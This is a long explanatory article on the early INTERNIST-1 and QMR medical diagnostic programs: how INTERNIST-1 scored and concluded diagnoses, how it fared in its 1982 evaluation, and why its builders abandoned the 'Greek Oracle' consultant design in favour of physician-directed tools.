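# The abandonment of the "Greek Oracle" model in medical diagnostic programs

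## What the Greek Oracle model was

The "Greek Oracle" model is a design for computer programs that help physicians diagnose disease. The physician types in the patient's symptoms, signs and test results, answers any questions the program prints, and waits for a diagnosis. Under the design that replaced it, the physician makes the diagnosis and uses the program to look up specific points, such as which diseases could cause a patient's fever and heart murmur together, or which signs would best confirm a suspicion of lupus. The program returns an answer within seconds or a few minutes.

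Both designs come from one project at the University of Pittsburgh. INTERNIST-1, begun in the early 1970s, applied the oracle design to all of general internal medicine, the non-surgical care of adults. Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on microcomputers from the mid-1980s, let the physician direct how the same stored medical facts were used. Members of the project published their reasons for abandoning the oracle design. Those reasons are relevant to any program that offers diagnoses, including today's programs built on large language models.

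### Some terms

Diagnosis means identifying the disease or diseases that account for a patient's illness. A physician takes the patient's history, examines the patient and orders tests, often over a long period, and sometimes starts a treatment to see whether the patient responds as someone with the suspected disease would. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Miller (2010) warns against treating this process as a single act of matching a name to a set of abnormalities.

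A finding is any item of information gathered on the way to a diagnosis (also called a "manifestation" in INTERNIST-1's papers). Examples are jaundice, raised blood sugar, a history of alcoholism and an age over 55. Absent findings also count, since not having a fever makes some diseases less likely.

A differential diagnosis is a list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings. In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) divide diagnosis into two basic activities: drawing up one or more of these lists, and then resolving each list into an answer. A designer can assign either activity to the program or leave it to the physician.

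A knowledge base is a program's store of medical facts, kept separate from the procedures that use them. By 1982 INTERNIST-1's knowledge base held more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 different findings. Each profile listed the findings reported in one disease, with numerical ratings attached. The knowledge base had taken 15 person-years to build. Because it was separate from the reasoning procedures, the Pittsburgh group could later drop the oracle design and keep the medical facts. Wolfram (1994), in *An Appraisal of INTERNIST-I*, judged the knowledge base to be the project's major result.

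A clinicopathological conference (CPC) is a medical teaching exercise in which an expert receives the record of a real and usually difficult case, reasons aloud towards a diagnosis, and then hears from a pathologist what the patient had. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes such cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital. These cases suited the makers of diagnostic programs because they contain plenty of clinical detail and a known diagnosis.

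### Two problems and a consultant

Jack Myers chaired Pittsburgh's Department of Medicine from 1955 to 1970, and the best clinicians sought him out when they could not solve a case. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls realizing in those years that internal medicine had grown far too large for any one person to know, and that busy practitioners often failed to consider the right disease, particularly an unusual one, even when they knew the facts that pointed to it. Myers was well placed to judge the size of the field. Miller says he had a photographic memory and habitually spent twenty hours a week in the library, and remembers him saying that it had once been possible to master all the established knowledge of internal medicine.

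A computer's memory seemed to Myers an obvious way to handle the quantity of medical knowledge, and he wondered whether the machine might also help physicians avoid overlooking a disease. A reference work that physicians could search quickly would partly meet the first need, and a list of candidate diseases that included rare ones would partly meet the second. Neither need requires a program that conducts the consultation and announces the result. That part of the design seems to have come from how Myers and his collaborator went about the work.

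Myers's collaborator was Harry Pople, a computer scientist at Pittsburgh. Pople had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and had worked closely with Herbert Simon, who studied how chess masters and other experts solve hard problems. Pople applied Simon's method to Myers, who talked his way through dozens of CPCs, explaining at each small step what a finding meant in context and why he was considering certain diseases. Myers compared the experience to psychoanalysis. Pople then wrote programs intended to reproduce Myers's reasoning, and some people jokingly nicknamed the project "Jack in the box".

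A program modelled on a consultant took on the consultant's role. Clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) probably contributed to this, because in a CPC an expert is given a fully worked-up case and asked for a diagnosis. Physicians would later use INTERNIST-1 in much the same way.

### From the first attempt to the editorial

Work on the first version took up much of 1971, but the program failed. Pople had built in a good deal of anatomy and disease physiology, and the program tried to reason from these first principles. It ran slowly and got stuck in loops. Miller adds that the running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. The program searched for a single explanation for all the findings, so it never settled on an answer when the patient had two unrelated diseases or a finding that no disease explained.

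Myers and Pople then simplified their approach. In their published recollections, Myers dates the basic structure of INTERNIST-1 to 1972, while Randolph Miller remembers that Myers and Pople were just giving up on the first approach when he joined in March 1973, as a second-year medical student who could program. On either account, they had settled on the new design by 1974. Miller took a year away from medical school in 1974–75 to work on it, and helped write the editing program that Myers used to build the knowledge base. The group had called its system DIALOG, for "diagnostic logic", until it learned that a company already owned the name.

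In August 1982 Miller and colleagues published the first systematic evaluation of INTERNIST-1, on 19 clinicopathological conference cases. They thought the program had done remarkably well for such simple methods, but called it a research tool, not yet reliable enough for use with patients.

The evaluation had shown that INTERNIST-1 could not follow the course of an illness over time or reason about where in the body a disease process was, and often could not recognize how severe it was. In the mid-1980s the project split over what to do next. Pople and his colleagues set out to fix these flaws in its reasoning with new algorithms, named INTERNIST-II and CADUCEUS. These needed a much richer knowledge base, and Myers soon lost patience, saying that he had already put a person-decade into the existing one and did not have another person-century left in him.

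Miller and Myers kept the knowledge base unchanged and built QMR around it. Fred Masarie, a physician who had left surgical training for computing, volunteered soon after the work began and became Miller's equal partner in writing the code. In a 2002 lecture, *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, Miller dates the change of philosophy to 1984–85.

INTERNIST-1's weaknesses did not by themselves show that the Greek Oracle model should be abandoned. After the same evaluation, Pople's group tried to make the program reason better, while Miller and Myers gave more of the reasoning back to the physician.

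Miller and Masarie (1990) named the model in retrospect, in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, a two-page editorial about how their own attitudes had changed over the previous decade. They believed that early developers had adopted too ambitious a model of diagnostic help, and that this was partly why so few physicians had taken up the programs.

### Three features

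The clearest short definition comes from Edward Shortliffe, who built MYCIN, a well-known program for infectious diseases, in the same period. His 1991 conference paper, *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, describes programs that physicians consulted for advice. The physician answered questions about the patient and otherwise deferred to the program's style of dialogue and its recommendations. Shortliffe says many medical programs from the first decade of artificial intelligence research worked this way, so the model was not unique to Pittsburgh.

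"Deferring" is a loose word, however. A physician may defer to a program on one matter and not on another. Three questions make the definition precise enough to test:

1. Who chooses the questions? Someone has to decide which finding to look for next.
2. Who combines the evidence? Someone has to weigh the findings for and against each disease.
3. Who states the conclusion? Someone has to declare that the patient has a particular disease and that the matter is closed.

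In the Greek Oracle model, the program does all three. Choosing questions and combining evidence were already recognized as separate tasks for a machine. Miller traces them to a 1968 paper by G. Anthony Gorry of MIT, who described one function that derives possible diagnoses from findings and another that selects the best next question, taking into account each test's cost and risk.

A consultation that Miller and colleagues printed with their evaluation shows all three features. The case was a CPC from 1969, a woman over 55 with jaundice, an enlarged liver and fluid in the abdomen. The user typed in 50 findings that were present and 15 that were absent, each in the program's fixed vocabulary, and then the word "GO". The program controlled the consultation from then on. It scored the possible diseases and narrowed them to two liver diseases, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis.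 To distinguish between them, it printed questions about cholesterol, fatty deposits in the skin and the shape of the red blood cells. It then printed questions about tests of kidney and liver function. The user replied "no" or "not available" to every question. The program then printed "CONCLUDE" and the name of the hepatitis, set aside the findings that disease explained, and started again on the rest. It concluded two further diagnoses, both complications of liver disease.

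Miller estimated that a full session of this kind usually took a physician 60 to 90 minutes, including translating the case into the program's terms and watching it work.

INTERNIST-1 had much more control over the reasoning than over the evidence. It had no access to the patient, so the physician still had to notice every finding, judge it worth reporting and put it into words the program would accept. The user could also decline to answer a question or stop the session. The project members stopped this one once the program had covered the major diagnoses. They wrote in their notes on the transcript that the program had probably almost reached the hepatitis diagnosis before it printed its first question. If so, the 65 findings a person selected at the start did more to settle the diagnosis than the questions the program chose.

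A program can also have some of the three features without the others. If it ranks diseases using whatever findings the physician chooses to enter, the program combines the evidence, but the physician still decides what to ask and what to believe. QMR could do this, and it kept a consultant mode at the level of INTERNIST-1 among its tools. A program can therefore be partly an oracle and partly a tool, and an argument against letting it state the conclusion may not apply to letting it weigh the evidence.

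### A name from the critics

In 1982 Miller and colleagues called INTERNIST-1 a "consultant" and counted it among the tools for "extending the capabilities of the physician". Its builders did not say they were setting out to make an oracle, but the goals Miller listed in the 2002 lecture are closer to that later caricature. The program was to lead the physician through a cost-effective investigation of the patient and produce either concluded diagnoses or a differential diagnosis.

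"Greek Oracle" is a critics' label, and the critics came from inside the project. Miller helped write INTERNIST-1. Masarie arrived after work on its successor, QMR, had begun, but he knew the knowledge base and QMR firsthand. They could therefore write with authority about how the old program worked and what it was like to use, but they also had QMR to recommend in its place. Masarie left the university in 1990, the year of the editorial, to form a company that sold QMR, and Miller discloses that he received royalties from the program and gave most of them to charity.

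Others accepted the description. Shortliffe, who worked at Stanford, thought the criticism correct. Van Ginneken, of Erasmus University Rotterdam, wrote in her commentary *Diagnostic Support* (1999) that physicians want a consultant they can ask directed questions, not a "black box" that produces a diagnosis without explanation. But she cites two editorials for the black-box claim, one of them Miller and Masarie's. Her agreement shows how widely the idea had spread by the end of the 1990s, but it is not independent evidence of what physicians wanted.

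## How INTERNIST-1 reached a diagnosis

INTERNIST-1 added and subtracted points to score every disease that could explain at least one of the patient's findings. It then compared the top-scoring disease with others that would explain much the same findings. When the top disease was far enough ahead, the program reported it, removed the findings it explained and started again on the rest. When the gap was too small, the program printed questions for the physician. Miller and colleagues described the procedure in eleven steps in 1982. Pople, who designed the program, described it more critically in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (1982).

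### The ratings

INTERNIST-1 calculated the scores from three ratings in its knowledge base. Evoking strength and frequency each described how a finding related to a particular disease, and import described the finding regardless of disease.

In the disease profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by heavy drinking, fever has an evoking strength of 0 and a frequency of 4. Most patients with the disease run a fever, but so many other illnesses cause fever that it doesn't suggest this one. Mallory bodies, clumps of protein that a biopsy can reveal in liver cells, have an evoking strength of 3 because alcoholic hepatitis is their most common cause, though not by an overwhelming margin. An evoking strength of 5 means that a finding is pathognomonic, or occurs in only one disease. For import, Myers gives a massively enlarged spleen as an example of a 5, since some diagnosis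 has to account for it, and loss of appetite as an example of a 1.

These numbers represent judgements. The medical literature seldom gave real percentages, so the people who built the profiles reviewed what it had and chose the nearest rating. Pople thought the frequencies were somewhat more reliable than the evoking strengths, because they could be based on published reports, while evoking strengths required long clinical experience. Miller describes two safeguards. A finding went into a profile only if two separate groups had reported it from their own patients, and Myers would not adjust the ratings to improve the program's results on particular test cases. The group did run hundreds of cases through the program during development, partly to catch mistakes and omissions in the profiles.

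If a disease's profile omitted a finding, INTERNIST-1 treated the finding as one that never occurs in that disease, so the correct diagnosis would lose points if the patient had that finding.

### Entering the case

The user had to enter each finding in the program's exact wording. Pain under the right ribs, for example, was "ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT". The user entered the findings that were present first, then typed "DENY" to mark the ones that followed as absent.

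The program could not record when things happened, so it put all the findings from an illness into a single list. Miller uses two patients to show what information this lost. One has appendicitis, with pain around the navel, followed hours later by pain low on the right side and then fever. The other has Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, with long-standing pain low on the right side and fever, followed later by pain around the navel. Their lists would be identical except that one would include "abdomen pain acute" and the other "abdomen pain chronic".

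For each finding that was present, the program looked up every disease whose profile included it. It pooled these diseases into a master list and then kept four lists for each disease on it:

- findings the patient had and the disease could explain
- findings that occur in the disease but that the user had reported absent
- findings the patient had and the disease could not explain
- findings that occur in the disease and about which the program had no information yet

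The first three lists supplied the score. The fourth supplied the questions.

### Scoring a disease

The program added points to a disease's score for each finding on the first list, according to the finding's evoking strength. It subtracted points for each finding on the second list according to its frequency, because a disease becomes less likely when something it usually causes is missing. It also subtracted points for each finding on the third list, according to its import.

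| Rating | Present and explained (evoking strength) | Expected but absent (frequency) | Present but unexplained (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | 20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | 40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | 80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has jaundice, a moderately enlarged liver, a history of chronic alcoholism and spider angiomata, which are small spider-shaped clusters of blood vessels in the skin. The patient has no fever. The patient also has one further finding, invented for this example, which has an import of 3 and does not appear in the profile of alcoholic hepatitis. The score for alcoholic hepatitis is then:

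| Finding | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | evoking strength 1 | 4 |
| Spider angiomata | evoking strength 2 | 10 |
| Liver moderately enlarged | evoking strength 1 | 4 |
| Chronic alcoholism | evoking strength 2 | 10 |
| Fever, absent | frequency 4 | −15 |
| Unexplained finding | import 3 | −10 |
| Total | | 3 |

The absence of fever canceled more than half of the 28 points from the other four findings. A fever would have added only 1 point.

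The points roughly double from one rating to the next. Pople explains that the builders meant two findings with an evoking strength of 4 to weigh as much as one with a 5, and two with a 3 as much as one with a 4. He also describes import a little differently, as a credit for findings that a disease explains rather than a penalty for those it leaves unexplained. With the same weights, both versions produce the same ranking. A disease either explains a finding that is present or leaves it unexplained, so switching from penalties to credits changes every disease's score by the same amount.

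A fourth component of a disease's score applied once the program had reached its first diagnosis. The knowledge base contained about 2,600 links between diseases, each recording that one disease causes, predisposes to, precedes or tends to occur alongside another. Any disease linked to an established diagnosis received a bonus of 20 points times the link's frequency. For instance, the profile of alcoholic hepatitis has a link with a frequency of 3 to a form of cirrhosis that often follows it. Once the program had diagnosed the hepatitis, this cirrhosis would start with 60 extra points, as many as it would get from six findings with an evoking strength of 2.

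Adding points in this way has a precedent in probability theory. A finding multiplies the odds of a disease by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the finding occurs in people with the disease divided by how often it occurs in people without it. If the findings are independent of one another, both among people with the disease and among people without it, the logarithms of these ratios can be added. Szolovits and Pauker describe INTERNIST-1's scores as crude and "somewhat like log odds" in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*.

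INTERNIST-1's evoking strengths were not likelihood ratios. Horvitz and Heckerman (2014), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper they wrote at Stanford in the 1980s, point out that the builders set each evoking strength by asking how strongly to consider a disease given the finding. The answer resembles the probability of the disease once the finding is known, but INTERNIST-1 added these answers together as if each were a separate increment of evidence. Horvitz and Heckerman show that, taken strictly, this treatment has an absurd consequence. If the probability of a disease given a new finding is the same whatever was known before, then the earlier findings had no bearing on the disease.

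An evoking strength already reflects how common a disease is, so a common disease got credit for being common every time another finding pointed to it. Findings that tend to occur together made the distortion worse. A patient with too much of one form of bilirubin (the pigment behind jaundice) in the blood will usually have it in the urine as well, and the program counted the two results as separate evidence. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that this biased the program towards the most common explanation. The scores could still be useful for ranking diseases, but nobody could read them as probabilities.

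### Competing and coexisting diseases

To turn a ranked list into a differential diagnosis, the program must determine which diseases are competing explanations of the same findings. If the top two diseases both explain the patient's jaundice, the program should choose between them. But if one is a liver disease and the other a lung disease, the patient could have both.

INTERNIST-1 separated these cases with one rule. Two diseases compete if the findings that one leaves unexplained are all among the findings that the other leaves unexplained. Put another way, they compete if the two together explain nothing more than one of them explains alone. Otherwise, they may coexist. Here is an invented patient with four findings:

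| Disease | Explains | Leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| A | jaundice, spider angiomata, enlarged liver | cough |
| B | jaundice, enlarged liver | spider angiomata, cough |
| C | cough | jaundice, spider angiomata, enlarged liver |

Disease A explains every finding except the cough, which B doesn't explain either. Adding B to A therefore explains nothing new, so the program treats them as competing diagnoses. A and C together explain all four findings, which neither does alone, so the patient may have both. If A has the highest score, the program groups it with B, tries to decide between them, and leaves C for later.

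The builders had originally hoped to group diseases with a fixed classification, in which each disease had one place in a tree of categories. But a disease could belong in more than one category. Infectious mononucleosis, for example, inflames the liver and also swells the lymph nodes. Alcoholic hepatitis can look like a blocked bile duct in one patient and like widespread death of liver cells in another. The rule avoided this problem by forming a new group for each patient from the diseases that explained the same findings.

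The rule could also fail because of a single finding. If B in the example could explain the cough, A and B would each explain something the other did not, and the rule would stop treating them as competitors, even if both were liver diseases and few patients ever had the two together. Szolovits and Pauker call the rule clever and say it worked well when coexisting diseases had clearly separate findings, but they found it weak on clusters of related disorders, such as the many effects of one disease that attacks several organs. Myers describes a related problem with diseases of this kind, whose very long profiles gave them an unfair advantage over diseases of one organ. The group split them into separate entries. Kidney damage from lupus, for example, became its own entry, which was linked to lupus and could compete with other kidney diseases.

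### Choosing questions

Once it had a group of competitors, the program checked how far the top disease was ahead. A lead of 90 points over the nearest competitor was enough for a diagnosis, and so was having no competitor at all. The figure is slightly more than the 80 points that a pathognomonic finding earned. With a smaller lead, the program chose one of three ways of asking questions:

- Pursuing, when the second disease was 46 to 89 points behind. The program looked for findings with a high evoking strength for the leader, any one of which might settle the matter.
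- Ruling out, when five or more diseases stood within 45 points of the leader. It asked about findings with a high frequency in those diseases, in the hope that several answers of "no" would thin out the field.
- Discriminating, when two to four diseases stood within 45 points of the leader. It looked for the answers that would push their scores furthest apart.

INTERNIST-1 asked first about the patient's history, then about the physical examination, then about laboratory tests in order of increasing expense and risk. It moved to the next level only when it had no useful questions left at the current one. It asked questions in small batches because, Pople says, re-scoring every disease after each answer took too long.

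The knowledge base also held about 6,500 relationships between findings, which stopped the program from asking misleading questions. For example, before asking whether the spleen was enlarged, the program checked that the spleen had not been surgically removed. After each batch of answers, it scored and grouped all the diseases again. A different disease might then score highest, and the questions would turn to another part of the patient's illness.

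### Concluding and starting again

A disease won by its lead over its nearest competitor, however low its own score. In the worked example, alcoholic hepatitis, with 3 points, would win outright if its nearest competitor had −87 or less. This allowed the program to diagnose by elimination, as physicians do. If only three diseases could explain a set of findings and two of them no longer fitted, it could diagnose the third without a biopsy to prove it.

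Pople reports one experiment on the idea, in which Sherman, a master's student at MIT, ran two procedures on the same 35 cases of birth defects. One used INTERNIST-1's strategy of comparing the leading diagnosis with its competitors. The other followed a different diagnostic program and accepted any syndrome whose score passed a fixed threshold. The first reached the correct syndrome in 34 cases and no conclusion in the other. The second reached the correct syndrome in 30 cases and no conclusion in four. It named a wrong syndrome in two cases, once alongside the correct one. The differences were not statistically significant, and Sherman had used neither INTERNIST-1's code nor its knowledge base. Still, as one would expect, missing and stray findings had lowered the scores of some correct syndromes below the fixed threshold even though they were well ahead of all the others.

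Elimination works only if the right disease is in the group. Pople names this as the main difficulty with the program's strategy, because INTERNIST-1 could not check whether it was working on the right problem. Frequent regrouping usually brought a suitable problem to the top eventually, but was not guaranteed to.

Sometimes INTERNIST-1 ran out of useful questions before any disease had a 90-point lead. If it was pursuing only one disease at the time, it relaxed its standard and announced that disease. If several diseases were still close together, it printed them in order of score with a message that it could not decide, deferred the problem, and moved on to other findings. Solving another problem sometimes gave it enough information to return to the first and make progress.

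After each diagnosis, the program set aside every finding that the disease could explain and repeated the procedure on the rest. It stopped when no remaining finding had an import above 2.

INTERNIST-1 could change its focus freely until it reached a conclusion. Once it had announced a diagnosis, the program could not withdraw it or reconsider the findings that diagnosis had explained, even if later answers contradicted it. Pople, writing about diagnostic programs in general, says that a program that narrows its focus by rule of thumb must be able to undo that step.

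### The procedure at work

The published consultation on the 1969 liver case shows most of these steps. After the user typed "GO", the program listed 24 findings that its leading disease, chronic active hepatitis, could explain and 15 that it could not, including a flapping tremor of the hands and high blood ammonia. Only primary biliary cirrhosis was close behind, so the program entered discriminating mode.

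The program first asked about cholesterol, since a high level would favour the cirrhosis and a low one the hepatitis. A liver biopsy might have told the two apart far better, but the program had to exhaust the cheaper and safer questions first. It later asked about kidney function, mainly to check whether the result of its next test could be trusted, because that urine test is unreliable in patients with kidney failure.

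After concluding hepatitis and then a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, the program returned to the tremor and the ammonia. Together they suggest hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance that liver failure can cause, and the program gave this diagnosis a bonus for its link to hepatitis. It asked whether anyone had taken a sample of spinal fluid. Nobody had, and the program had nothing else useful to ask, so it concluded encephalopathy under the relaxed standard. It printed "CONCLUDE", as it had for hepatitis, so a physician could not tell from that line that encephalopathy had fallen short of the usual lead.

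Pople published another consultation, on a less difficult patient, as *Internist-I transcript* (1982). A man with a history of alcoholism had fever, jaundice, weak legs and failing kidneys, and had been in contact with rabbits or other small mammals. The hospital's doctors had correctly diagnosed leptospirosis, an infection that people catch from animals. INTERNIST-1 began with five liver diseases and set aside the animal contact. Four "no" answers about abdominal pain lowered the scores of all the liver diseases, and leptospirosis rose to the top. After a question about shaking chills, leptospirosis had no close rival, and a positive blood test confirmed the diagnosis. The program then returned to the liver problem and correctly attributed it to leptospirosis too. It never reached a conclusion about the kidney failure, despite asking at least twenty more questions.

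Pople thought that most experienced physicians would have considered leptospirosis from the start. The program reached that diagnosis, but only after asking questions about a problem the patient did not have. Pople says this was common in complex cases and rarely led to a false conclusion, but it made the sessions longer than necessary.

These transcripts also show that when the program asked for findings of a certain type, such as skin abnormalities, the physician could type in any finding at all. A well-chosen finding could change the ranking.

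The user could not propose a disease for the program to assess, or tell it to consider the kidneys instead of the liver. The program also did not explain why it had asked a question. Myers recalls that students often wanted to know, and had to ask an instructor or look up the ratings themselves. Physicians who tried INTERNIST-1 on real patients complained to Pople that they could not see where its questions came from or tell whether it had considered their own ideas about the case.

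### The 1982 evaluation

Miller and colleagues tested the program on CPCs. They chose cases from 1969 because they had not run any of that year's cases through INTERNIST-1 before. They left the knowledge base unchanged throughout and gave the program only what the expert discussing each case had been told, which did not include the pathologist's results. Researchers still use CPCs. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) built a test for language models from 7,102 of them.

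The group reviewed 42 cases, of which only 19 qualified. They rejected any case with a major diagnosis missing from the knowledge base, since the program could not name a disease it did not contain. They estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a typical case has three major diagnoses, the chance that all three are covered is about 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, which is close to the 45% of cases that qualified.

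Excluding cases with diseases missing from the knowledge base was reasonable for testing the program's reasoning, and the group reports that the excluded diagnoses were no rarer or more complex than the others. But it overstates how useful the program would be as a consultant. A physician would not know beforehand whether the patient's disease was in the knowledge base, and in more than half of that year's cases at least one major disease was missing. The group also read the final diagnoses before entering any cases, so the person who chose and worded the findings may well have known the answer.

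The 19 cases included 43 major diagnoses, meaning diseases central to the patient's problem. The study compared the program with the clinicians who had cared for the patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and with the experts who had discussed the cases at the conferences. A diagnosis counted as definitive if the program or physician stated it outright, and as tentative if it came first on an unresolved list of possible diagnoses.

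| Major diagnoses | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive and correct | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Tentative and correct | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Definitive but wrong | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Tentative but wrong | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Counting both kinds of correct answer, INTERNIST-1 made 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), the clinicians 28 (65%) and the discussants 35 (81%). The program came close to the hospital's own doctors but was well behind the experts. In 11 of the program's 18 misses, the clinicians, the discussant or both also missed the disease. The program correctly made seven diagnoses that the clinicians or the discussant had missed.

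INTERNIST-1 compares better with the physicians on the accuracy of its definitive diagnoses. It made 22, of which 17 (77%) were correct. The clinicians were right in 23 of 31 (74%) and the discussants in 29 of 40 (73%). These differences are far too small to rank the three, but they suggest that wrong diagnoses were not the program's main weakness. It made fewer definitive diagnoses than the physicians did and missed more diseases. In four of its five definitive errors, the discussants had also made a wrong diagnosis.

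### What went wrong

Besides the problems with time, anatomy and severity, Miller and colleagues found errors in both the knowledge base and the program. A disease profile might omit a finding or contain a wrong rating. The program sometimes scored diseases badly, failed to evaluate a complicated patient's condition as a whole, and attributed findings to the wrong cause.

The last of these was its greatest failing and occurred six times. When INTERNIST-1 settled on a disease, it treated that disease as the explanation for every matching finding in its profile, but the profiles listed a disease's causes along with its effects. In one case the program concluded that the patient had hepatic encephalopathy and used it to explain the patient's low blood potassium. Low potassium can help to trigger encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate explanation for it, but never did.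 Pople gives another example. High pressure in the veins around the liver can make a patient vomit blood, but only if it has first produced swollen veins in the gullet. The profile listed both findings but did not record that the vomiting depended on the swollen veins.

This fault took effect when the program reached a diagnosis. If the program attributed a finding to the wrong disease, it removed that finding from the scoring. The finding could then no longer lead the program to consider other diseases, and the physician could not restore it.

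INTERNIST-1 also made anatomical errors. One patient's stomach was being compressed from outside, and the program could not distinguish pressure from a swollen pancreas from that of a liver mass. It diagnosed liver cancer, but the patient had pancreatitis. Two more failures came from not recognizing severity, once in a low potassium level and once in how far blood vessel inflammation had affected an organ.

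Miller and colleagues called the lack of an overall view "tunnel vision". INTERNIST-1 worked on one group of competing diseases at a time and could use the links between diseases only after it had diagnosed one of them. An experienced physician might see from the start that trouble in the liver, the kidneys and the blood had a single cause. Patients with several conditions are still difficult for today's programs. In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), six language models interviewed simulated patients with one to four conditions, and none identified the exact set in more than 10% of cases.

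Most of the group's proposed remedies involved rebuilding the knowledge base. They wanted to insert intermediate states, such as abnormal handling of bilirubin, between each disease and its findings. A disease could then explain a finding only if the program had confirmed the state that produces it, and the program would no longer count two results of the same disturbance as separate evidence. Pople took up this work in CADUCEUS.

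The group judged INTERNIST-1 too unreliable for clinical use. They said that the CPCs could only illustrate its strengths and weaknesses, and that no result on such cases would have validated it for use with patients. Validation would require a prospective trial comparing it with clinicians on accuracy, cost-effectiveness and danger to the patient, after the group had improved both the knowledge base and the program.

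## The published case for abandoning the model

Miller and Masarie gave the Greek Oracle model its name in 1990, but the argument against it took shape over several years. In September 1983, when Miller spoke in Heidelberg about the problems facing consultant programs, he still expected to build a better one. The published version, *INTERNIST-1/CADUCEUS* (1984), lists the faults that the group would have to correct before anyone could use INTERNIST-1's successor, CADUCEUS, and estimates that this would take another five to ten years. It also names four problems for all programs of this type, which a group could solve without abandoning the oracle model: designing an efficient interface, completing the knowledge base, replacing simple rules of thumb with more complex reasoning, and finding a way to validate the program for clinical use.

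Within about two years Miller and Myers had changed direction. In 1986 the QMR group described INTERNIST-1 as purely a diagnostic consultant and QMR as more of an information tool, and acknowledged that nobody had yet formally evaluated QMR in that role. The group based the change on its experience with INTERNIST-1 and its view of how physicians work.

According to Shortliffe, the 1990 editorial found two faults in the oracle model. It wasted physicians' special skills as observers, and it gave them too little control over how a program applied its knowledge to a particular case. Miller's other writings supply further reasons. Together, they give five:

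1. Physicians seldom lose all their diagnostic ability on a hard case.
2. A physician knows things about the patient that nobody can tell the program.
3. A full INTERNIST-1 consultation took too long for everyday practice.
4. The knowledge base was worth more than the program that reasoned with it.
5. The physician remains responsible for the diagnosis.

The group concluded that the physician should run the diagnosis and the program should supply specific help on request. Some of the group's reasons concern who should choose the questions, and others concern who should state the conclusion. The complaint about time is separate, because a fast program could still do both.

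### Physicians on hard cases

INTERNIST-1 worked through every case from start to finish, however much the physician already knew. Miller says the project members came to realize that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when a case is difficult. A full consultation is a slow way for a physician to get the answer to one specific question.

The 1982 evaluation supports this view of physicians. The hospital's clinicians got about two-thirds of the major diagnoses right, even though the cases were difficult.

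A program that waits for questions may not be the best help for physicians who have settled on the wrong disease, because they have little reason to look anything up. About a quarter of the clinicians' definitive diagnoses in the INTERNIST-1 evaluation were wrong. Myers had hoped that a computer would help physicians who overlooked the right disease. A physician can't ask a reference tool about a disease that never came to mind, although a question about the findings might bring it up. A program that works through the whole case could show the overlooked disease without being asked, as INTERNIST-1 sometimes did in the evaluation.

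Physicians' competence is a good reason not to let a program take over the whole diagnosis, but a weaker reason to make the program wait for instructions. A designer could have the program review the case unprompted and list diseases the physician had not mentioned, while leaving the conclusion to the physician.

### What nobody can tell the program

In a 1990 essay that he quotes in his history, Miller described diagnosis as eliciting "a portion of the patient's life story". The physician learns how the patient lived before the illness, how the illness has changed that life and how the patient understands it. INTERNIST-1 had several thousand terms for symptoms, signs and test results, but few for these parts of the patient's story.

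Miller wrote the essay against a proposal for "human-assisted computer diagnosis". The proposal's author pointed to the many errors human diagnosticians make and argued that collecting the data and making the diagnosis are independent tasks. If so, a physician could examine the patient and leave the diagnosis to a program, roughly as INTERNIST-1's users did. Miller replied that a diagnosis is more than a label for a set of descriptions, and that evaluating a patient well takes broad knowledge of people as well as of diseases.

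The published INTERNIST-1 consultations give Miller some support. In the 1969 liver case, someone had checked for a flapping tremor of the hands and measured blood ammonia before the program started. A physician usually does that only after suspecting liver failure, so whoever collected these data had already done part of the diagnosis.

The leptospirosis case counts against abandoning the model. INTERNIST-1 had the crucial fact, the patient's contact with animals, but at first disregarded it. That was a fault in reasoning that a better program might not have.

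The premise also conflates two kinds of missing information. A richer vocabulary could have let INTERNIST-1 record the order in which symptoms appeared, but it would not have helped with a sign that nobody noticed. Myers says that QMR did not solve the problem of time either. Its new design did make the gap less dangerous. A physician reading QMR's list of candidate diseases could remember that the pain had come before the fever and discount some of them, whereas INTERNIST-1 went on to a conclusion without knowing the order.

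Diagnostic programs that use language models accept an account of the illness in ordinary prose, including the order of events and remarks about the patient's home life. This removes most of the difficulty caused by INTERNIST-1's vocabulary, but the account still omits signs that nobody noticed and answers to questions that nobody asked the patient.

### Blois on judgement and computation

Ten years before the editorial, Blois (1980) made a more general argument in *Clinical Judgment and Computers* about the division of work. He observed that medical care involves many separate inferences, all of which a person can make by judgement and some of which a computer can make by computation. He thought the evidence was good enough to identify the ones a computer could make. He also thought that people had been asking where medicine could use computers, when the more important question was "Where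 must we use human beings?" He expected the tension between physicians and computer advocates to continue until someone explored that question properly.

Blois pictured a case as a funnel. At the wide end, the patient has just arrived with a complaint, and almost anything about the patient might matter. The physician uses general knowledge of the world to decide what to pursue. At the narrow end, the physician faces a well-defined problem with a limited set of possible answers, and explicit rules work well. A computer is therefore most useful late in a case, after a person has decided what the problem is.

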